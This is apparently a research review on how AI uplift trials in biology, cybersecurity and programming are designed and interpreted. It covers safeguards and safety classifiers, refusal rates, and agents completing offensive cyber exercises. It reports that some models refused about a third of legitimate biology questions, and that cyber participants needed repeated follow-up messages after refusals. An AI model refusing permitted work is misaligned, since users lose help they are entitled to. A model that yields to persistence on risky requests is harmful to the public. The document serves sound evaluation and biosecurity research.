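When participants work by hand, the uplift estimate depends partly on their manual skill. If most novices fail because they handle samples badly, better instructions will do little for them. A robot that follows instructions reliably removes that obstacle, so the outcome depends more on the quality of the instructions. In the three-stage example with materials supplied, a machine that raised the chance of carrying out a plan from 0.1 to 0.8 would increase the AI's benefit from 4 percentage points to 32, with no change in the AI.

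Automation could also reduce uplift. Smith and colleagues explain that Ginkgo's staff wrote all the procedures its machines followed. Anyone using such a laboratory gets part of the method ready-made, so they have less need for a chatbot to provide it. How much of the method the user still has to supply determines whether the facility complements the AI or substitutes for it.

Robots can already do versions of two tasks that Active Site's participants did by hand. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review a system that combines language models with a two-armed robot and performs cell culture about as well as people do. They also cite experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA by following scripts from an OpenAI model. Automation would not have solved every problem in the trial, because a robot would also have combined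 the wrong materials when a model recommended them for assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a good estimate of AI's effect when people can combine it with tools that automate laboratory work.

Measuring how much automation changes uplift would require four groups: people with and without AI, working by hand and in an automated laboratory. Neither OpenAI project used this design. The Ginkgo project compared its result with a published record, but the two efforts differed in much more than the use of AI. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the earlier team, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, had tested 1,231 mixtures. GPT-5 had about 24 times as many attempts.

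GPT-5's biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and the Jewett laboratory's paper, and also began using better DNA and cell extract. Because these changes happened together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Jewett called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was hard to know how much his published work had helped. The best evidence that GPT-5 itself contributed is that it suggested a cheaper set of ingredients, central to Jewett's result, before it had access to his paper.

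### Who can use such a laboratory

These projects had ample resources and expert supervision, so they provide little evidence about what an unaided individual could do. The Ginkgo paper has more than 50 authors. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that people chose the scientific goal and set the limits for GPT-5's work. Staff prepared and loaded the materials, and changed some of the solutions when early results varied too much. Even the 40% saving comes from follow-up tests in small tubes, which Smith and colleagues describe as a manual format. OpenAI acknowledges that the work still needed human oversight and experienced operators.

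People and software also caught mistakes. GPT-5 once specified a negative amount of water, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, and the laboratory's technicians noticed the error and ran the experiments anyway. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates of samples that GPT-5 designed, partly because of the software check. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because it expected some to fail.

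Materials remained a constraint in both projects. Smith and colleagues left out most of the enzymes that GPT-5 suggested because they could not buy them. In the DNA project, OpenAI postponed proposals that needed special supplies the laboratory did not have. A robot would therefore be of little use to a person who has an AI system but no supplies. Supplies also become the main expense once machines do the handwork, and Smith and colleagues say that they cost more than staff in an automated laboratory.

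The objection is convincing for someone working alone, but less so for an organised group. Chan and colleagues argue that lone actors remain limited by their expertise and by physical execution, whereas groups can pool skills and facilities to act on an AI's advice. This is a judgement, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with treating AI advice, skills and facilities as complementary inputs. The Active Site estimate is a better guide to novices working by hand than to a group with trained staff and automated equipment, and the OpenAI projects do not measure uplift for either.

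Access to automated laboratories may also widen. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* attributes their development partly to cheaper robots and to AI that lets people control equipment in ordinary language. Ginkgo's Jason Kelly compares his laboratory's progress to Waymo's self-driving cars about five years ago. He has a commercial interest in the comparison, but if he is roughly right, uplift estimates based on manual lab work will apply to fewer people as these laboratories spread.

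## Access to the AI, to tools and to other people

Studies differ in what they let people use "with AI" and "without AI". People with AI may have one model or several, with or without safeguards, for an afternoon or for months. People without it may have the whole internet, older software or an expert to ask. Uplift is the difference in performance between the two conditions, so changing what people can use in either one can alter it even if the task and the model stay the same.

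### The AI arm's bundle

Active Site gave its AI arm a changing set of models. Hong and colleagues chose three developers whose models scored well on tests of laboratory knowledge. They blocked all other LLMs to keep the quality of help similar, and let participants switch freely between the permitted ones. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the AI text in the trial, Google DeepMind's 33% and Anthropic's the rest. The results therefore apply to the set as a whole and don't show how much any one model helped.

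Developers released new models during the trial. The team added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so participants could use GPT-5 in only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 in only the last five. The newer models were available for a larger share of some tasks' sessions than others. Measuring RNA opened in session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of that task's 17 sessions. If the AI had helped much more with that task, nobody could have told whether the task or the newer model was the reason.

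*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes updates that reach everyone in the AI arm at once from updates that reach only some people. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between arms stays fair, but the study estimates the effect of a system that changed during the study. If it reaches only some people, those in the same arm no longer receive the same treatment.

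Developers can also change a model without renaming it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests while the researcher's team was preparing its experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. A study that runs for months needs the developer to keep one version available throughout, or at least to say when the model changes.

Tools affect how much a model can help its user. Active Site's participants could upload images to the chatbots, but they had no software built for laboratory biology. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised for biology make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, a step the general models often got wrong in the DNA-assembly task. If the AI arm had used such a system with the same laboratory equipment, it might have done better on that task.

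Participants could use the AI only during sessions, on laptops and phones that the trial provided. Outside the trial, people can use a chatbot every evening and come to the laboratory with a plan. The restriction could have lowered the estimate of uplift, because the AI arm couldn't plan at home, or raised it, because fast answers were more valuable when both arms had to do all their reading in laboratory time.

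People with access to AI also don't always use it. Two of the 77 people in the AI arm withdrew within two days without opening the AI tools, and some of the others hardly used them. The main analysis still counts all 77, because dropping the people who ignored the AI would have undone the random assignment. It therefore estimates the effect of offering people AI. If the AI helps its users, that effect is smaller than the effect of using it.

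### Safeguards on or off

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also add safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block some of them. Participants in Active Site's study used models without safety classifiers, but the models could still refuse requests because of their training.

A study measures what an ordinary user gets if the model's safeguards are on, and comes closer to measuring what the model can contribute if they are off. A null result with safeguards on could mean that the model knows too little, that the safeguards work, or both, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if the safeguards failed. A null result with safeguards off is more informative, because turning them on would be unlikely to make the model more helpful. If uplift is large with safeguards off, researchers still have to find out how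 much of it would reach the public.

In red-team exercises such as RAND's, teams planned a hypothetical attack with an LLM's help. If a public model refuses some of the participants' requests, the exercise partly measures the model's safeguards. The scores don't distinguish participants who give up after a refusal from those who get a useless answer, so researchers need to record refusals separately.

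*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) examines this problem without human participants. "Uplift" here means a change in benchmark results relative to a stated form of access, such as the same model without an added safeguard. The study compares the share of legitimate questions that a system blocks or alters, how much more often it intervenes on risky requests than on similar harmless ones, and the accuracy of the answers that get through. Mahato makes no claim about human capability or biological risk.

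Mahato put additional safeguards behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and tested the combination on 47 risky requests, each matched with a harmless one. With one of the safeguards, the system intervened on all 47 risky requests and 21 of the harmless ones, a gap of 55.3 percentage points. The whole gap came from Opus's own refusals, with no contribution from the added safeguard. Another added safeguard reduced the gap by 4.3 points.

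Opus refused every risky request before it reached either safeguard, so neither had a real chance to help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash provided a better test because its own refusals did not distinguish risky from harmless requests. With Gemini, the two safeguards widened the gap by only 2.1 and 6.4 points, too little to rule out chance.

Refusal rates in Mahato's results also vary widely between models and between sets of questions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of a set of legitimate biology questions meant to detect excessive refusals, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Opus 4.5 refused none of the questions in a test of ordinary biology research, but in another set of 104 pairs, each matching a harmless request with a risky one, it refused 31 of the harmless requests and 92 of the risky ones. Two human uplift studies using models with equal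 knowledge could therefore get different results only because one model refuses more of the participants' requests.

Counting refusals is still a poor substitute for testing people. A system may answer with a warning or remove part of its answer, and the count doesn't show how much useful information is left. Mahato tried to measure this with AI graders, but they were right 36% to 59% of the time about whether an edit had added or removed information of a given kind, below the required 90%.

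### The comparison arm's bundle

A comparison arm always has some technology. One researcher who spoke to Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before AI coding assistants, so anyone studying those assistants has to specify which older tools the comparison arm keeps. Some studies allow that arm only basic internet search, while others give it different software or a human expert.

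Participants in an "internet only" condition may now encounter AI, because search engines often put an AI-written summary above their results. Someone who looks up a laboratory method may read a language model's answer without having chosen to use one. Active Site blocked these summaries, along with chatbots and other known AI tools, so that its trial would not partly compare one AI system with another.

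Blocking the AI summaries also made the comparison arm less like the public, because most people who avoid chatbots still see these summaries when they search. Active Site's comparison is the right one for estimating what AI adds to an internet with as little AI as possible. A study estimating what a chatbot adds to the internet as people now use it would leave the summaries on, and would probably find less uplift. Neither comparison can exclude AI completely, because ordinary web pages may contain AI-written text.

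Contamination occurs when people in the comparison arm use the AI that the study means to withhold. Suppose that using AI raises everyone's chance of success by the same amount, D. If a share u of the AI arm and a share c of the comparison arm use it, then

expected risk difference = (u − c) × D

Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, so the difference, D, is 20 percentage points. If 90% of the AI arm and 10% of the comparison arm use AI, the success rates are 28% and 12%. The measured difference is 16 points instead of 20, and the risk ratio is 2.3 instead of 3. If the AI misleads people, contamination makes that harm look smaller too.

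Contamination is a greater threat to uplift studies than to most drug trials, because almost anyone can open a chatbot at home, while patients in a comparison arm usually can't get the drug. In Active Site's end-of-study survey, 65 of the 76 people in the comparison arm said they had never used AI during the study. Two said they had used it once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. If the other 11 had all used AI as much as the AI arm did, the risk difference would, by the formula, have shrunk by about a seventh. That is too little to hide a large effect, though some people may not have admitted to breaking the rules.

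Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four people who admitted using AI and reached the same conclusions. This is a useful check but would be a poor main analysis, because people who break the rules may be more determined than other participants or struggling more. It is better to prevent violations, as Active Site tried to do by using restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on its network and putting the two arms in separate rooms. The separate rooms also made it harder for people with AI to pass on what they had learned. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that an amnesty after the study could encourage participants to admit violations.

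Active Site's ban on human help applied to both arms and covered email, chatrooms, messaging and posting on forums. Blocking these channels only in the AI arm would have mixed the effect of AI with the effect of losing human advice. If both arms had been allowed to use them, people without a chatbot would have had more reason to ask for help, so the trial would have compared AI with whatever advice participants could find. A few people with a biologist in the family might have had a large advantage. A stranger on a forum could also have replied with a chatbot's answer, and the researchers might never have known.

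### Uplift over what is already available

A study whose comparison arm has no AI estimates total uplift, the full gain from having the AI. If the comparison arm has an existing AI system instead, the study estimates marginal uplift, the gain that a new system adds over the existing one. Marginal uplift is a suitable measure for deciding whether to release a model, because withholding the model prevents little harm if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

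Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of marginal uplift. The trial compared a pre-release version of Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Ten people used each model, and none of them had a scientific education or had studied beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with their assigned model as their only source. No one carried out any part of the plans.

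Reflection AI hid the models' names from participants. An expert scored each plan against 14 weighted criteria, which made up 80% of the final score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence of stages.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Excluding that person lowers the Kimi K3 mean to about 1.1 and leaves only one participant in each group with a score above zero. Reflection AI acknowledges the outlier and says the difference is not statistically significant. It also notes that the trial covered only one virus and did not test laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to materials or whether the plans would work.

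Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no arm without AI, which would normally rule out any conclusion about total uplift. But scores could not fall below zero, so people without AI could not have done much worse than the Beam group, and Beam's measured gain in this sample can't have exceeded 0.4 points. The missing arm matters more for Kimi K3, because we can't tell whether the person who scored 56 would have done well without AI.

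The small sample is a bigger problem. Even if one novice in four could produce a high-scoring plan with Beam, a group of ten would include no such person about 6% of the time. The task was also so hard for these participants that most scored zero whichever model they used, which makes the models difficult to compare. The trial is therefore weak evidence that Beam offers nothing beyond Kimi K3, and it supports the claim that Beam is safer even less.

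Safeguards could explain part of the difference between the models, if it is real. Reflection AI found that Beam refused 65% of the high-risk biology requests in a benchmark, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Yet on a test of knowledge about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 scored 60%. Beam's users may therefore have received less help because it refused more often, rather than because it knew less. The result would then depend on the safeguards staying in place, which a developer cannot ensure once other people run the model on their own computers.

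### When the baseline rises

Small marginal gains can add up to a large total. For example, if developers release five models in turn and each raises the success rate by 3 percentage points, the total gain is 15 points.

| Best AI available | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Model 2 | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
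| Model 3 | 19% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Model 4 | 22% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Model 5 | 25% | 3 points | 15 points |

Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds only 3 points to what people already have, even though the five models together have more than doubled the success rate. One researcher described this to Paskov and colleagues as a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly warming water. Each model's uplift looks even less alarming as a ratio, which falls from 1.3 for the first model to 1.14 for the fifth.

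Small steps are also much harder to detect. A trial would need about 3,100 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the fourth and fifth models, but only about 100 in each arm to detect the fifth model's total uplift. A developer that ran a trial with 100 people in each arm before every release, comparing each model with the previous one, would probably get five null results while the success rate rose from 10% to 25%.

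Marginal uplift can be defended as a measure because it matches the decision a developer faces. Withholding the fifth model would prevent at most the last 3 points, because the fourth is already available. This argument is good when the existing model is open-weight, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. It is weaker when the existing model is available only through its developer's service, because that developer could still withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards. The argument also depends on what other developers do, and if they all rely on it, none of them is responsible for the total uplift.

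A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs to know the total uplift, because the threat depends on how many people can succeed, whichever model helped them. Marginal results can give that total only if someone has measured every step on the same task with similar people. Marginal results also depend on the comparison model. Kimi K3 was a demanding baseline because it had the highest scores of the 13 models that Reflection AI tested on two broad biology benchmarks. A weaker baseline might have made Beam's contribution look larger.

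A trial with three arms could measure both kinds of uplift by giving one group no AI, another an existing model and the third the new model. Later trials could reuse the same existing model as a reference. An open-weight model suits this purpose because researchers can store a copy and run the same version years later. They would still have to recruit a new group to use it each time, since people's familiarity with AI changes.

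## Expertise and skill with AI

People bring two kinds of skill to an uplift study, and either can raise or lower uplift. One is knowledge of the subject, such as biology or programming. The other is elicitation skill, the ability to get useful answers from an AI system and to recognise wrong ones. A person may have only one of these, like a virology professor who has never used a chatbot.

### What a novice gains and what an expert gains

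Experts have less to gain from an AI because they already know many of the answers, but they are also more likely to notice when it is wrong. A simple model of a single question includes both effects. Let k be a person's chance of answering correctly without AI, and m the chance that the AI gives that person a correct answer. The person accepts a correct answer with probability a. If the answer is wrong, the person notices with probability d and goes back to their own. Assuming that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the person's,

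uplift = m × a × (1 − k) − (1 − m) × (1 − d) × k

The first term is the gain on questions the person would have got wrong alone. The second is the loss on questions the person would have got right alone but got wrong because they believed the AI. Subject knowledge raises k and d. Elicitation skill raises m, because better questions get better answers, and it also raises a and d.

The figures below are invented, and a is 90% throughout.

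| Person | Correct alone (k) | AI gives a correct answer (m) | Notices a wrong answer (d) | Correct with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who asks well | 5% | 60% | 10% | 54.5% | 49.5 points |
| Novice who asks badly | 5% | 20% | 10% | 18.5% | 13.5 points |
| Expert who checks answers | 70% | 60% | 80% | 80.6% | 10.6 points |
| Expert who rarely checks | 70% | 60% | 10% | 61.0% | −9.0 points |

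The first novice loses only about 2 points by believing the AI's wrong answers, because they would have got nearly all of those questions wrong anyway. The expert who rarely checks loses 25 points this way and does worse than with no AI.

Experts can gain more than novices when a task has many steps. Suppose a project needs five correct answers, each independent of the others. The novice who asks well succeeds 5% of the time with AI and almost never without it, a gain of 5 points. The expert who checks answers goes from 17% to 34%, a gain of 17 points. The novice's risk ratio is still far higher, because the novice's success rate without AI is close to zero. This calculation leaves out two further advantages of noticing a mistake: the person can ask again, and in a laboratory they avoid wasting time and materials on bad advice.

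### Novices and experts at a computer

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024), an early study, compared how much GPT-4 helped 50 biology experts and 50 students with written tasks. Some participants in each group had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

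The larger gain for experts is weak evidence that they can make better use of advice. An even split of 50 people puts 25 in each arm, which is only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in a later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, six made up of questions and two of longer coding or design problems. Ten people without science degrees answered the questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding or design problems, and most did only one. The researchers randomly assigned these 47 to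 work with or without AI.

Participants in the AI condition could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare the models' answers. They had up to 1.5 hours for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest problem. Participants in the comparison condition could use the internet but not AI tools.

AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but the confidence interval they report, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and when success is rare, an odds ratio is somewhat larger than the risk ratio. Here the risk ratio is about 3.4 and the risk difference is about 12 percentage points, both of which are large.

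Assisted novices beat experts on three of the four task sets for which there were expert scores. The experts worked without AI.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 27.7% | Novices without AI 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Practical work with pathogens | 41.3% | Novices without AI 10.4%, experts 31.0%, average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, model alone 49.2% |
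| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | Model alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 27.8% | Average model alone 10.7%, best model alone 21.1% |

The comparison with experts is uneven because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 1.5 hours. Some novices had also evaluated language models or practised writing prompts before, so they may have had more elicitation skill than most people. Because the experts never used AI, the study doesn't show whether they would have gained more or less from it than novices did.

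AI failed to help on only one task set, a long virology design problem. The AI group scored 53.4% and the comparison group 58.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the problem. They suspect that this removed much of the need to search the literature, which an AI could have done. If so, supplying the paper hid some of the uplift.

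### When the person is the limiting input

On most of the task sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices using AI. In molecular biology, assisted novices scored about half as high as a model alone. They could have roughly doubled their scores by copying that model's answers, so the limiting factor was how they used the model, not its knowledge.

One reason is that novices could not reliably tell which answers to accept. Of the participants with AI, 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Even when they reported complete confidence, they were right only about 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues observed that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking an answer helps only if the person checking knows enough to judge it, and a novice who rejects a correct answer loses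 the benefit of using the AI.

Refusals seem a less likely reason. In their written responses, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, although some may have had trouble without mentioning it.

The real gap between assisted novices and models alone may be smaller than the measured one, because the researchers could identify the best model after scoring, while novices had to choose between answers without knowing which model was best. As an exception, novices beat every model on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online, so the exception is doubtful.

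If the user is the limiting input, a better model may raise measured uplift very little until people learn when to trust it. Training, or an interface that makes good answers easier to recognise, could also raise uplift without a new model. A study of people using AI provides little evidence about what an AI could do with hardly any human involvement. This gap matters most when the product is text or code. In a laboratory without robots, a person still has to do the physical work, so a model's score alone is not a realistic alternative to an assisted novice's.

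### Experience and AI use in the Active Site trial

Active Site tried to teach its participants some elicitation skill. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on writing prompts, using images and documents, and dealing with AI errors, with exercises that did not involve the study's tasks. Because both arms took the course, the trial measures the effect of AI access on novices with this training, but not how much the training itself helped. Measuring that would require another group with AI access and no course.

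Participants still used the AI very differently. They averaged 23 prompts a day, but the total text exchanged ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Forty per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image for analysis, even though growing cells involves judging how they look.

Heavier AI use was not clearly associated with success in cell culture, the only task for which Hong and colleagues examined this, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The odds ratio for success was 1.39 for heavier use (confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for the number of images uploaded (0.59 to 1.52). These results are compatible with a sizeable benefit, no effect or some harm.

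The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the AI, so even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. Someone who is struggling may ask many more questions than someone who is doing well, which could hide a real benefit from using the AI more. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting skill than participants had gained from the course and practice.

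The trial also tested whether AI access helped some kinds of participants more than others. It found no significant difference by prior biology experience (P = 0.27), prior experience with LLMs (P = 0.12) or nonverbal reasoning (P = 0.90). But detecting a difference in uplift between two equally sized groups takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size, and this trial was too small to establish even the average effect on cell culture.

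Higher reasoning scores were associated with similar increases in the odds of success in the comparison arm and the AI arm (odds ratios of 1.95 and 1.84), and a direct test found no sign of a difference between them. The association was statistically significant only in the comparison arm, but the two p-values were close to the threshold, one just below it and the other just above. The difference in significance therefore does not show that the AI made up for weaker reasoning.

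The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it could not show how experts would have done. Hong and colleagues suspect that expertise matters. Many biology benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical language, and a novice may not know how to ask such a question or spot a faulty answer. Consistent with this, participants with AI came to think between weeks 2 and 8 that it had helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more.

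Researchers often limit participants' expertise so that a result applies to a defined group. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of written plans, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set a minimum and maximum level of expertise for 527 non-experts. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a major or minor in the subject. The researchers also tried to balance prior experience with LLMs across their groups. Balancing this experience keeps it from distorting the comparison, but the average result doesn't show how much it matters.

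The floor differed between the four subjects in the study, and one subject had no floor. Gupta and colleagues found that uplift varied by subject and attributed this to the model's uneven abilities. Differences in what participants already knew could also have contributed.

### Experienced programmers on their own code

The clearest test of people who already know their work very well comes from software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so that each programmer's work with AI could be compared with their own work without it.

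Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings. So people who know a task thoroughly can still misjudge whether AI is helping them, which is a good reason not to rely on self-reported uplift.

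The slowdown could reflect the programmers' expertise, since they worked to high standards and the AI lacked much of their knowledge of the code. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly found larger gains for less experienced workers. But the slowdown could also reflect limited skill in getting good results from AI. Although 93% of the programmers had used LLMs before, only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them used in the trial. The researchers gave them basic training in Cursor, but that may not be enough to change how someone has worked for a decade. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of the 20 possible causes they examined, so a single explanation is unlikely.

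A second METR trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) estimates that the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speedup.

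METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI speeds up most, and METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than it estimated. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part.

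As people get better at eliciting useful work from AI, the most skilled users become less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Growing skill therefore makes recruitment harder, as well as making results harder to interpret. The change among the returning programmers cannot be used to measure how much skill matters, because the models improved and the programmers gained practice between the trials, and the design does not separate the two effects.

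Giving everyone AI is one way to keep such people in a study. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer Claude model for the same eight-hour programming task. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older model achieved in eight. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot measured only marginal uplift.

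### Skill levels in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity studies have compared people at different skill levels more directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a RAND trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice attacks on purpose-built systems, half of them with AI. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds but did not include expert attackers.

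On the easiest complete exercise, AI access raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Hardly anyone in either group finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, so Aguirre and colleagues treat the larger gain for novices as limited evidence that AI narrows differences in skill.

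Novices gained most on the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than an equal advantage at every step. If so, a test that covers only the early steps would overstate how much AI helps novices finish. The same caution applies to *Script Kiddie Uplift*, in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight security tasks, and those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average.

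Among people who finished an exercise in the RAND trial, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either. They are also less trustworthy than the success rates, because random assignment doesn't make the finishers in the two arms comparable. If AI helps weaker novices finish, the AI arm's finishers will be less able on average.

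The measured uplift also depended partly on how people responded to refusals, and persistence is a different skill from knowledge of computer security. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

Defensive work shows a similar pattern. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that an LLM helped people most in detecting network intrusions, a task they had less direct experience with.

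Contest results also suggest that AI gives skilled people a smaller relative advantage. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a contest run by Hack The Box, a training company, with 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the ratios also reflect other differences between the teams. The lower ratio could still mean a larger gain in percentage points if top teams solve many more challenges without AI.

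The RAND team later removed most of the human involvement. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and act on the results itself. People provided simple instructions that required no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved every exercise in under an hour, including those that almost nobody with a chatbot had finished in eight hours.

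The people using the AI probably limited what it achieved, which would explain part of the difference, but the agent also used models from 2026, while the participants with AI in the original trial had used models from 2025. A fairer test would give the older models to an agent or the newer ones to people with a chatbot. The cause of the difference matters less for a practical forecast. A study of novices using chatbots can soon become a poor guide to what novices can do, because an agent may need much less knowledge and skill with AI from its user. However, the exercises had no active defenders, so success at them does not show that an attack on a defended system would work.

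### Whose uplift matters more

Studies of dangerous capabilities usually recruit novices. Gupta and colleagues point out that AI developers' safety policies largely define the risk in terms of help to non-experts. Some people argue that this is the wrong group to study, because experts already have most of the complementary inputs. Experts can carry out a plan, recognise bad advice and often get into a laboratory, so they may need only one missing answer to succeed, while a novice given the same answer would still face many other obstacles.

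The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts, and that experts need the help less. Zhang and colleagues worry mainly about the number of people, arguing that AI is giving more of them access to knowledge that used to require years of training. A small gain for many people can matter more than a large gain for a few.

The disagreement depends partly on how many novices and experts would try, as the earlier three-stage example shows. An AI that raised the chance of a sound plan to 90% increased a novice's chance of success from 1% to 1.8%, or 0.8 percentage points. The same AI would raise the chance of success from 68% to 72%, or 4 points, for an expert who has a laboratory and materials, makes a sound plan 85% of the time and carries it out 80% of the time. If members of both groups were equally likely to try, novices would account for more of the additional successes whenever they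 outnumbered such experts by more than five to one.

That number depends heavily on the assumptions. If novices could carry out a sound plan only 1% of the time instead of 10%, they would have to outnumber the experts by 50 to one. If an expert's success also did ten times as much damage, the ratio would be 500 to one. The argument for concentrating on novices is therefore strongest if they have a reasonable chance of carrying out a plan, which planning tasks don't measure.

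The same task is rarely suitable for measuring uplift in both experts and novices. Trained biologists would probably pass Active Site's cell culture task without help, which would leave almost no room for uplift. On a task hard enough to challenge them, most novices would fail with or without AI. A fixed task also can't show whether AI lets experts attempt things they would not otherwise have tried. Researchers would need tasks at several levels of difficulty, with experts and novices randomly assigned to work with or without AI at each level.

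No one appears to have published a randomized trial of expert uplift in a laboratory. Anthropic has tested experts on planning tasks. In OpenAI's laboratory projects, trained staff carried out an AI's suggestions, but there was no comparison arm. The cybersecurity and programming trials are poor substitutes for a laboratory trial. RAND's participants did not include experts, and METR's experts were doing routine work that they could already do without AI. Neither trial tested the strongest case for expert uplift, in which an expert has everything needed for a difficult project except one piece of knowledge.

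## Time and number of attempts

An AI system can make people faster without enabling them to do anything they couldn't eventually have done alone. If a study has a deadline, some people will meet it only because the AI made them faster, so the gain in speed appears as a higher success rate. The size of that increase depends on when the deadline falls.

### From speed to success

Suppose everyone still working on a task has the same chance of succeeding each day, however long they have been trying. If λ is their rate of success and T is the time they have, the share who succeed by the deadline is

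1 − exp(−λT)

Here λT is the time people have divided by the average time they would need with no deadline. Now suppose AI doubles λ, which halves the average time. If people without AI need 20 weeks on average, three studies with different deadlines would get these results:

| Deadline | λT without AI | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
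| 1 week | 0.05 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 1.95 | 4.6 points |
| 20 weeks | 1 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 1.37 | 23.3 points |
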